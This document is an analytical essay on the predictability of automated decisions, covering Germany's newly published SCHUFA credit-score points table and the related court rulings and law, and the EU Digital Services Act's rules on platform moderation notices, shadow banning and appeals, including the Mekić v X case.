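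Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that if advice ignores cause and effect, applicants may do things like open dummy credit card accounts, and the lender will then retrain its model, which changes the advice. They propose designing the model and the advice together, accounting for how each recommended step affects both the features the model uses and the applicant's real ability to repay. In their tests on real and partly simulated credit data, this reduced the incentive to game the model.

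König and colleagues go further and say that decision-makers should recommend only steps that can make people better qualified. This would keep applicants from wasting effort on a proxy that is about to lose its predictive value. But the decision-maker has to know what causes what, and König and colleagues admit that full causal knowledge is rarely available. The restriction also does little to help a reliable borrower whose thin credit file makes her look risky, since she needs what Cofone and Strandburg call error correction rather than improvement.

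### Whether a lender should keep to its advice

Wachter and colleagues proposed that decision-makers could agree by contract to grant the better outcome to anyone who met the stated conditions within a set period. A borrower told to pay off $1,300 by December would then get her loan if she did, even if the lender had since changed its model.

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, object that an unconditional promise to lend to people who follow its advice could ruin a bank. In a sudden recession, the bank might have to lend to many people who had followed the advice but were now likely to default. They suggest that the bank state the exceptions beforehand, for example by tying them to a public economic index, or give its advice an expiry date. It could also promise to honour 90% of its advice in normal times, 70% in certain bad conditions and none in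 a crisis.

The percentages are accurate, but an applicant can't tell whether she will be among the 10%. An expiry date is much more useful to her because she can compare it with the time she needs.

Ferrario and Loi also suggest adding the promised cases to the training data, labelled as approvals, so that the new model will tend to approve them. This would make broken promises rarer, but it would also train the model to approve borrowers before anyone has observed whether they repay.

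A binding promise to approve applicants who follow its advice would give a lender a reason to recommend real improvements, since it would bear the losses if those applicants defaulted. But the lender might also ask for more than it needs, to be safe, or give only the reasons the law requires. The best compromise is probably a promise that covers changes taking months rather than years, with published exceptions and an expiry date. A lender with money for only 20 loans would also have to limit how many people it made the promise to.

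## Germany's published credit score

Almost every adult in Germany has a file with SCHUFA, a private credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people. Banks, phone companies, online shops and landlords use its scores to judge whether someone is likely to pay. SCHUFA used to keep its formula secret, as FICO still does in the United States. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it introduced a new method on 17 March 2026 and published the points used to calculate the score. A borrower can now look up how a new credit card will affect her score before she applies, whereas US borrowers get a rough idea from a reason code only after a refusal.

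### From trade secret to points table

In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA's method was a trade secret. This covered the formula, the general values that went into it, the weights, and the way SCHUFA sorted people into comparison groups (Blasek 2025). People knew only generalities. For example, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court that heard a case about the old score, mentioned that defaults, insolvencies and frequent moves were known to count against a person.

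Someone who was refused a loan could not find out why. The bank referred her to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The lawyer Beata Hubrig describes this in a commentary titled "Transparency only once it hurts" (Hubrig 2026, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*).

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and, if it makes automated decisions about them, get meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. SCHUFA argued that it did not have to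 explain any decisions because it did not make them.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA had told her the score but not how it had calculated it, according to the law firm page *EuGH Schufa Score darf nicht allein maßgeblich für Kreditwürdigkeit sein*. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, an analysis of the judgment by the think tank cep, points out that such a decision is prohibited in principle. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and it could no longer leave all the explaining to the banks.

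In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how much different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

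Neither judgment required a bureau to publish its weights to everyone. SCHUFA gives other reasons for the change: its previous scores dated from 2016, people now take out more small loans and use more comparison sites, and they want control over their data. The judgments probably contributed too, since a bureau that must explain individual scores on request has less to gain from keeping its method secret.

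### How the points add up

The new score runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calculates it by adding up the points it awards for each of twelve criteria. The table shows four criteria that depend on ordinary choices about accounts, cards and shopping. The last two rows omit some intermediate steps.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | None: 117; one: 82; two: 44; three or more: 0 |
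| Enquiries by companies outside banking, past 12 months | None or one: 99; two: 71; three: 40; four or more: 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | Under 6 months: 0; 6 months: 14; 1 year: 23; 5 years: 59; 10 years: 74; 15 years: 81; no card: 24 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Under 3 months: 0; 3 months: 3; 1 year: 12; 4 years: 23; 10 years: 49; 20 years: 69; no contract: 18 |

These four criteria together are worth up to 366 points. When SCHUFA introduced the score, time at the current address was worth up to 94 more, and the other seven criteria made up the remaining 539.

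A person's score depends on SCHUFA's definitions as well as its points. SCHUFA counts only credit cards with a credit limit, so debit and prepaid cards neither add nor subtract points. It counts a bank contract only if it carries a credit risk, as a loan, a lease or a current account with an overdraft does.

Suppose Jana has had a current account with an overdraft for ten years and a credit card from the same bank for five. She has not applied for an account or card in the past year, and one phone company has checked her credit. She then moves to another city. An internet provider and a furniture shop check her credit in the same month, and she opens an account and a credit card at a cheaper bank. She can keep her old account and card or close them.

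| Criterion | Before | After, old contracts kept | After, old contracts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and cards, past 12 months | 117 | 82 | 82 |
| Enquiries outside banking | 99 | 71 | 71 |
| Oldest credit card | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| Oldest bank contract | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| **Total for these criteria** | **324** | **261** | **153** |

Under the March rules, she could have lost up to another 94 points by changing her address. If she had closed the old contracts and they no longer counted, she could have lost up to 265 points in total without earning less or missing a payment. A little over a year later, the enquiries would no longer count either. She would then be back to at least 324 points on these four criteria if she had kept the old contracts, but only 251 if she had closed them.

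When the score was secret, Jana could not have known that closing an account she no longer needed would lower her score by 108 points. She can now decide whether keeping it open is worth the fees.

The table also shows that getting a first credit card to build up a credit history can lower a score for more than a year, which few people would have guessed. Someone with an old bank account but no credit card gets 24 points for having no card. If she takes one out, she loses those 24 points and another 35 for the new contract. Just over a year later, she has the 35 points back, but the card earns her only 23, one point less than having none. It raises her score only after that. Someone who expects to need a loan within a year is therefore better off waiting to get her first card.

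### Enquiries and the 28-day rule

When a score counts enquiries, people can lose points for comparing offers. SCHUFA says that under its old scores, every credit card request through a comparison site counted as an enquiry. It now counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. If Jana approached four banks over four months, she would get no points for that criterion, but if she approached all four within 28 days, she would still get 82. Under the same rule, the checks by the internet provider and the furniture shop counted as one enquiry. If they had checked her credit two months apart, she would have got 40 points instead of 71.

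SCHUFA also says it has halved the weight of enquiries, from 40% in its previous score for banks to about 20%. The new figure is consistent with the published points, since the two criteria in the table are worth up to 216 points out of 999, or 22%.

The borrower does not fully control whether an enquiry happens. SCHUFA explains that each company decides whether to run a check, and that this may depend on whether the customer is new, how often she orders and how much she spends. She knows how much a further enquiry will lower her score, but when she buys a sofa on account she may not know whether the seller will make one.

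### How many companies use it

A published score helps people only if the companies they deal with use it. SCHUFA reported in 2026 that about 25% of the companies that had used its older scores for particular industries had switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of the year. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so SCHUFA has given all customers until the end of 2028.

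For now, a borrower can calculate her new score exactly and still be judged on an old one. That may also be true after 2028. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also offers other models, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. SCHUFA denied being opaque, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). But a separate score for mortgages is a considerable gap, because a mortgage is probably the largest loan most people take out.

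Companies may also consider more than the score, as regional banks do when they assess customers (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*). The points table does not include any lender's cut-off, so although Jana knows that closing her old account would lower her score by 108 points, she does not know whether that drop would lead a lender to refuse her a loan.

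### What people complained about

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) examined complaints that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. Its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), is a qualitative study of especially striking cases, so it cannot show how common any problem is, even among people who sought advice.

Many of the complaints were about the changeover. People whose finances had not changed saw their rating fall from "excellent" or "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or worse. One man said he had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but the new system gave him 695 points. Another said the old system had raised his rating and the new one had lowered it sharply a day later.

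SCHUFA responded that the old and new scores are not directly comparable. That may be correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a phone company now rates him lower. The published table explains the new score but not the change, because the old score's calculation is still secret. One consumer complained on 18 March, the day after the launch, that he could not see what had lowered his rating or how to improve it. How to improve it should be easier to work out now than under any earlier SCHUFA score. Even so, people who asked SCHUFA about their own case reported getting general information or no reply. One who wanted to correct the date he had moved into his home was told to supply a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for.

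Other people understood the criteria but objected to losing points for switching to cheaper banks, electricity suppliers or phone companies, as consumer advisers usually recommend. Judging by the table, the penalty for switching suppliers is probably milder than some of them feared, since a customer loses no points for the first enquiry outside banking in any twelve months and 28 for the second. The complaint is stronger for banks, because a customer loses 35 points for the first new account and can lose years of history by closing the old one. According to vzbv, data protection rules may prevent SCHUFA from counting a contract indefinitely after it ends, and SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

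SCHUFA defends the criteria on statistical grounds. It says that people who apply for many accounts and cards in a year default more often, and that someone who has held a card for a long time has shown that they can handle one. A 22-year-old told advisers that this treated the normal facts of being young as risks. His age did limit his points. If he had opened his first account with an overdraft at 18, he would have 23 of the 69 points for that criterion, and he could do nothing to gain the rest sooner. The consumer advice centre quoted by the Ostfriesen-Zeitung nevertheless thought that younger people were only partly right to feel disadvantaged.

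Some people said they felt forced to choose contracts and providers with the score in mind. Fuller and Hayek thought rules were meant to let people adjust their conduct in this way, but they had in mind rules that forbid something harmful. Nobody, SCHUFA included, thinks it is wrong to leave an expensive bank. When reliable people pay higher fees to protect their score, they bear what Milli and colleagues call a social burden. Publishing the table has made that burden easier to see and perhaps larger.

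### Room for gaming

Those complaints are also the closest thing to evidence that people are changing their behaviour because of the published score. They don't show whether the score has become less accurate as a result, and it is too early to tell from default figures. The first loans that companies granted using the new score are less than nine months old, and most companies were still using other scores.

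The criteria give borrowers some idea of what to expect. A borrower cannot quickly get a fifteen-year-old credit card, and she cannot simply claim to have one, because companies report most of the relevant facts. One of Cofone and Strandburg's prerequisites for harmful gaming is that people can change the feature easily enough, and this is the prerequisite that most often fails here. Unfortunately, features that are hard to change are also of little use to someone who wants to improve her score this year.

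Enquiries are easier to manipulate. The 28-day rule is meant for people who compare offers, and when they use it they are correcting an error rather than gaming the score. But SCHUFA also applies the rule to completed contracts. Someone in financial trouble who takes out three credit cards over six months loses all 117 points for that criterion, but only 35 if they take out all three within 28 days. The other criteria may pick up some of the extra risk, but anyone can find this loophole by reading the rule, and it would be most valuable to the people the criterion is meant to identify.

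Halving the weight of enquiries limits the damage. SCHUFA attributes this change to the growth of online shopping and comparison sites, not to gaming, but it has the same effect as the robust rule in the Kenyan experiment, which put less weight on behaviour that people could easily change. The new score also uses far fewer criteria than the roughly 100 that Hesse gives for its predecessor, which could make it less accurate even if nobody games it. To find out, SCHUFA or an outside auditor would have to apply both scores to the same borrowers and compare how well each separates those who later defaulted from those who repaid.

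### The ruling of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about how much SCHUFA must reveal about its old scoring method. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, along with the types of data used and the default risk attached to each score. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores.

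The appeal court in Dresden had largely agreed with them. According to Hubrig, it would have required SCHUFA to disclose its weights almost without exception. The Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside, at least in part, and the Dresden court must now hear the four cases again (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, a person has a right to the more detailed explanation only if a company's decision about a contract depended substantially on the score.

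That would be very hard for a rejected customer to prove, because she cannot see how the bank decided. Some German courts had still left the burden of proof with her, and had not required SCHUFA to help, on the grounds that it could not see how the bank decided either. The Federal Court of Justice eased this burden. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses the contract shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, likewise concludes that consumers can now prove their case more easily, although SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now.

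In Vredenburgh's terms, the ruling strengthens backward-looking accountability but does almost nothing for forward-looking agency. Hubrig objects that the court has turned a right to control one's data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The court's reading has some support in the GDPR, since Article 15 links the duty to explain a system's logic with automated decisions, and there may be no such decision to explain until someone has relied on the score. But it means that a person cannot use Article 15 to prepare for an application, because she has to be turned down first.

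The ruling matters less for the new score, because anyone can read the points table. But SCHUFA published that table by choice, and the ruling would not stop the company from withdrawing it. The ruling matters a good deal for people whom companies still judge by the old industry scores or the mortgage score.

### What the new scoring law requires

A month later, on 20 November 2026, a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act came into force. Under certain conditions, it permits automated credit scoring as an exception to Article 22. The text and the reasons for it are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the section.

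Anyone who asks must receive, in clear and simple language:

- the personal data and criteria behind the score
- the relative weights of the criteria that influence it most
- an account of how much the score means, for which the committee suggests a comparison with other parts of the population
- the scores themselves and who received them

The bureau must keep this information for a year. The person may also contest a decision based on the score, give her side and have a human decide. The committee expected about 20,000 such challenges a year and allowed companies fifteen minutes for each, which suggests the reviews would not be very thorough.

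The section also limits when a bureau may count an unpaid debt. The bureau may count it if there is a court judgment or something similar, or if the debtor has acknowledged the debt. Otherwise, the creditor must normally have sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the debtor that a credit bureau might take the debt into account. A debt that the person disputes cannot be counted this way. This part of the law comes closest to Fuller's standard, because the person learns what will happen while she can still prevent it by paying.

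The wording of section 37a does not make the right to information depend on a refusal. Whether the section restores what the Federal Court of Justice had just denied depends on how far it reaches, which the courts will have to settle. In a joint position adopted on 26 November, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities take the view that the section applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22, because EU law would not let Germany go further. On that reading, SCHUFA could perhaps still tell someone who has not yet applied for anything that there has been no decision to explain.

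### The problem of the address

Section 37a also bans scores from using a person's name, age, sex or address data, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and sensitive categories of data such as health. Under the previous law, a bureau could use address data as long as the score was not based on it alone. The committee thought this rule took too little account of the risk of discrimination and was easy to evade, so the new ban on address data has no exceptions.

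This poses a problem for SCHUFA, which had published a score with up to 94 points for time at the current address. SCHUFA could argue that length of residence is not address data, since it does not reveal whether someone lives in a rich or a poor neighbourhood. The committee's concern about discrimination also applies less obviously to length of residence. But SCHUFA needs a record of where someone lives and since when to calculate it, and a ban without exceptions leaves little room for such a distinction. Dropping the criterion looks safer. *Schufa* (Hartmann, 2026) still described a score with twelve criteria on 21 October, and it is not clear what SCHUFA has done since the ban took effect.

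It would gain little by arguing that a particular use of its score falls outside Article 22. The data protection authorities say that all scoring needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and that a company relying on its legitimate interests should consider the reasons behind the section 37a bans whether or not the decision is automated. Their position does not bind the courts, but they supervise the bureaus.

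Business groups opposed the ban. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, singled out the ban in a statement saying the draft failed to create legal certainty. Companies that sell address data had argued that their areas usually contain fewer than ten households, so they rarely misjudge anyone on the basis of a whole street. This addresses the complaint that the data are crude, but not the objection to judging people by their neighbours.

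In the committee, the far-right party AfD objected that a score based on less data predicts less accurately, so lenders will make loans to people who cannot afford them. It also predicted that borrowers would consent to the use of banned data to get better terms. This second objection is serious because section 37a keeps the GDPR's exception for explicit consent. A borrower who needs the money may well agree, and if most reliable borrowers do, refusing could start to look like a bad sign.

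The ban on using age also has a limited effect. SCHUFA can no longer use a person's age directly, but up to 150 points depend on how long she has had her oldest credit card and her oldest bank contract. Someone who took out both at 18 would not get full points for the card until she was 33, or for the contract until she was 38.

If SCHUFA removes the address criterion, people who have just moved will benefit. SCHUFA would have to either lower the maximum score to 905 or spread the 94 points over other criteria. If it spread the points, the table that borrowers have been able to plan around since March would no longer be correct.

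## Reasons for removing posts and accounts

A German borrower can now add up her SCHUFA points, but she does not know what total a lender will accept. The large social networks, by contrast, publish long rules about what people may post, with definitions, exceptions and examples, but users often cannot tell how a platform will apply them to a particular post.

### From the written rule to the outcome

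Moderators follow internal guidance as well as the public rules, and this guidance may contain exceptions that users have never seen. *Öcalan's Isolation* (2021) is a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up and funds to review its moderation. Instagram had used its rules on dangerous individuals to remove a post that invited people to discuss the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, an imprisoned founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK. Meta then found that its 2017 guidance allowed people to discuss such individuals' prison conditions, but that it had accidentally lost this guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018, so moderators had worked without the exception for about three years.

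Classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, make moderation outcomes diverge further from the written rules. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically and uniformly across Europe.

Suppose a platform bans threats of violence but allows jokes and news reports. Its classifier scores each post from 0 to 100. The platform deletes posts that score 95 or more and gives the author a strike. It shows posts that score 70 to 94 only to the author's followers and leaves the rest alone.

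| Post | Breaks the written rule? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plainly worded threat | Yes | 97 | Deleted, one strike |
| The same threat with a misspelt word | Yes | 55 | None |
| "My sister will kill me if I'm late" | No | 78 | Shown only to followers |
| A news report quoting a threat | No | 96 | Deleted, one strike |

Someone who knew the written rule perfectly would predict only the first result correctly. The platform can also change these thresholds without rewriting the rule. In January 2025, for example, Meta announced that it would require a much higher level of confidence before its filters removed content.

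Real classifiers make both kinds of mistake. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the accuracy figures that platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% for its automated moderation, which means that about 4 in every 100 items it flagged had broken no rule. Its recall was 52%, so it missed nearly half of the items that had broken a rule.

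These mistakes accumulate when a platform counts strikes. Suppose it suspends anyone who gets five strikes in 90 days. A crime reporter publishes 20 posts a day, and the classifier wrongly deletes 1% of them. On average, she gets a strike every five days and loses her account in less than a month, unless she wins appeals in time. Someone who posts one real threat a month gets at most four strikes in 90 days and keeps the account.

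### When a post stays up but few people see it

A platform can also leave a post online but keep it out of search results and recommendations. Users call this shadow banning when the platform does not tell them. Shadow banning is the hardest case to predict because people cannot learn from experience. Someone whose post is deleted at least knows that something about it was unacceptable, but someone whose post reaches 50 people instead of the usual 5,000 cannot tell whether it was restricted, badly timed or dull. She is also unlikely to appeal against a decision she does not know about. In *The Shadow Banning Controversy* (2022), Savolainen describes the theories that users develop when they lack this information as "algorithmic folklore".

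Platforms may restrict posts that don't break any rule. According to *The need for greater transparency*, platforms say they limit access to "borderline" terrorist and extremist content by ranking it lower, putting warning labels on it or stopping it from earning money. A user who had checked that her post was just within the rules would not expect these restrictions.

Platforms do have a reason for keeping quiet, because feedback helps spammers. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested how many harmless words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it past a filter. With no feedback, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough. A notice about every hidden post would give spammers the same kind of help. The experiment used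 email filters that are now very old, so its figures are a poor guide to modern platforms, but being able to test a filter probably still helps spammers.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

One aim of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" (Article 1, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). Several later articles cover what users can know about moderation, either before or after a decision.

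Article 14 covers what users can find out beforehand. A service's terms must describe the restrictions it may impose and how it moderates content, including its use of algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be in clear language, and the service must tell users about significant changes to them. The article does not require the service to publish its classifiers' thresholds or its detailed guidance for moderators.

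Under Article 17, a service that restricts someone's content or account must send them a statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction begins. The article explicitly covers demotion, which means making content less visible. The statement must include:

- what the restriction is, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind it
- whether the service used automated means to find the content or make the decision
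- the law or contract term that the service relied on, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law gives no benchmark for this, which largely leaves the level of detail to the platforms.

Article 17 also includes an exception to address gaming. Services do not have to give reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This exception is fairly well targeted, because it denies spammers feedback on each attempt while leaving the rules public. But the platform decides who is a spammer, and a small business that a classifier mistakes for one gets no notice, so it may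 never discover the mistake.

Articles 20 and 21 give users two ways to challenge a decision. They have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. They can also go to a certified outside dispute body, usually at little or no cost, but its decisions do not bind the platform. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Small platforms are generally exempt from these three articles, but not from Article 17.

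Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems (the software that chooses and orders what people see) and why some parameters matter more than others. This helps authors understand ranking in general, but it does not entitle them to be told that a particular post has been ranked low. For a low ranking, Article 17 requires a statement of reasons only when the platform ranked the post lower because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. If the system ranks a post low because it predicts that few people will be interested, the author gets no statement, although the effect on her may be the same.

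Users can sometimes avoid this kind of ranking. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed that is not based on algorithmic recommendations when they reopen its apps, according to Golunova's *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025). Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reports that an appeal court later raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. A chronological feed is about as predictable for authors as a feed can be, but readers, not authors, decide whether to use one.

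### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, paid X $9.68 a month for a Premium account. On 11 October 2023, he posted about criticism of an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse online, warning that it would mean scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people to find a small number of criminals. Two days later, other users told him they could no longer find his account.

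X had stopped suggesting Mekić's name when people tried to mention him, and had removed his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him. He asked for an explanation and got a standard reply saying that a specialist might respond "in select cases". In a November email, which Mekić said he never received, X explained that it had automated systems for posts that might be associated with child sexual exploitation, and that safeguards were meant to protect journalists and researchers. X's lawyers did not identify the post that had triggered the restriction until January 2024. They said X had reviewed the post further, found that it broke no rules, and lifted the restriction.

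Mekić sued without a lawyer, using a simplified EU procedure for claims of up to €5,000. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected X's main defences:

| X's defence | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The case was too complex for a small claims procedure. | The procedure limits the value of a claim, not its difficulty. |
| Mekić could still use the main functions of his account. | He did not get everything he could expect under the contract. |
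| X's terms let it withdraw paid services at any time and for any reason. | Such terms are unfair under EU consumer law, so X could not rely on them. |
| Article 17 covers specific content, and X had restricted a whole account. | Restricting the account also restricted every post in it. |
| X had sent three messages about the restriction. | None met the requirements. Even the January letter did not describe the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it. |
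| A platform of X's size could not be expected to send such notices. | X had not shown why, and the DSA demands more of large platforms. |

The court accepted that preventing the spread of child abuse material was important enough to justify intervening. But Mekić had not posted any, and his being flagged by an automated system did not excuse X.

On 5 July 2024, the court declared that X had broken its contract and awarded Mekić $1.87, about six days' subscription. X also had to pay his costs of €162.43 and give him an effective point of contact within two weeks, or pay €100 a day up to €100,000. The court found that X had also breached Article 17, but it did not formally declare this breach or order a new statement of reasons, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him.

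In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believes that this was the first ruling on shadow banning and on the duty to state reasons under Article 17, as well as the first award of damages under the DSA. Strictly, the damages were for breach of contract. X complained at the hearing that the small claims procedure allows no appeal, so the judgment appears to be final. A parallel case about Mekić's right of access to his data under the GDPR continued, and Leiden University (2025) reported that the parties were back in court in March 2025.

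The ruling establishes that platforms cannot hide a restriction like this one, but it would not have helped Mekić avoid being restricted. He had followed the rules, so he could have foreseen the restriction only if he had known that X's classifier could confuse criticism of a law on child abuse with child abuse material. Users also cannot act on the warning in X's terms that anything may happen at any time, and the court did not let X treat that warning as permission.

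The technology blog Techdirt objects that Article 17 forces websites to explain their decisions to trolls, and that it seems to outlaw shadow banning even against malicious users. The criticism is fair, because the exemption covers commercial spam but not someone who harasses people for fun and opens a new account whenever he loses one. But a broader exemption would also remove notice for people flagged by mistake. X's system wrongly flagged Mekić as one of the people it was meant to catch, and if platforms were exempt from notifying suspected abusers, X would not have had to notify him.

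### How specific the reasons are

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 131 million statements in the public database of platforms' reasons and found that 99.8% cited a breach of the platform's own terms and 0.2% cited illegal content. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences in the field for the facts behind a decision, one for content and one for accounts. The one for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use." In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok said only that it had acted on its own initiative. AliExpress, an online marketplace, was more helpful, for example telling a seller that a product had the wrong brand name.

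In the same data, platforms classified only 0.08% of visibility restrictions as demotions. They put another 8% under "other", and nearly all of these were limits on distribution, such as making a video ineligible for TikTok's main feed. Reduced visibility was therefore about a hundred times as common as the restrictions labelled as demotions.

More recent studies found similar problems. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, and 18 of them did not explain why the item fell under the rule. Only one met a stricter standard, which required a specific fact about the item. It told a developer that their browser extension requested two named permissions it did not use. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements before the author checked the results. But *Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Eßer and Spanakis, 2025) also found that TikTok's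 statements and the rules behind them were often too broad to tell users what they had done wrong.

These studies examined the copies in the database, which may contain less information than the messages users receive. For example, the messages must include how to challenge a decision, but the database has no field for this.

The form may also encourage vague answers. Ranucci and colleagues note that platforms must choose one of 17 categories, including a general one for other breaches of their terms. Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Any banned post also breaches the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the general category. The form has no category for decisions about who may have an account.

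Many decisions are missing from the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared it with the platforms' transparency reports for the second half of 2025. X reported taking 20.87 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but the database contained no statements for them. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on user content, while the database contained about 170,000 statements. Differences in counting may explain part of these gaps, and a missing entry does not prove that the user received no notice. But the actions missing for X are of the same kind as the restriction on Mekić.

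*Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the database's design and 3.52 billion statements and concluded that it falls short of its objectives. The database is also of little use to someone deciding whether to post something. It leaves out the posts for privacy reasons, so users cannot compare their post with earlier ones as a lawyer can compare a case with similar ones that courts have decided.

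### Complaints and account bans

The European Commission has done more about how users appeal than about the quality of the reasons they receive. In October 2025, it made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid blue ticks, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

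On 30 November 2026, the Commission made promises from Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Within four months, Meta must let users who appeal explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission is still investigating how Meta handles the visibility of political content.

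These changes should help someone who needs to prove that an account belongs to her. They will help less if she does not know what she is accused of and so cannot tell what evidence to attach. They also do not settle who will read that evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that people whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to another AI system. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes the head of Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, as saying that the organisation documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026. Such reports show that the problem persists but not how common it is. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean Meta was complying with all the relevant rules. The Commission currently has no open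 case on Meta's moderation or complaint procedures.

In January 2026, the Oversight Board announced its first case about how Meta permanently disables accounts. The case concerned an Instagram account that had repeatedly broken the rules, including by threatening a journalist. Meta banned the account even though it did not have enough strikes for automatic removal. In June, the Board raised "due process concerns" about Meta's handling of bans, as Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

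A strike limit gives users fair warning only if the platform keeps to it. But with a fixed limit, an abusive user knows how many violations he can commit before he is banned, and a serious threat may justify a ban on its own. The platform can deal with this by publishing a list of violations that lead to an immediate ban, so that everyone else can rely on the limit. In December, the Board took up another case, still undecided, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture (Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026)).

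### Whether rules and reasons change behaviour

The best evidence that announcing rules gets more people to follow them comes from Reddit, a network of discussion forums that mostly set and enforce their own rules. In *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation* (2019), Matias posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions in a large science forum. Newcomers became about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and on average 70% more of them took part.

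Explanations after a removal may help too. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is important for large platforms because they could not write millions of explanations by hand. However, the explanations were not randomly assigned, and forums that explain removals may differ in other ways from those that don't.

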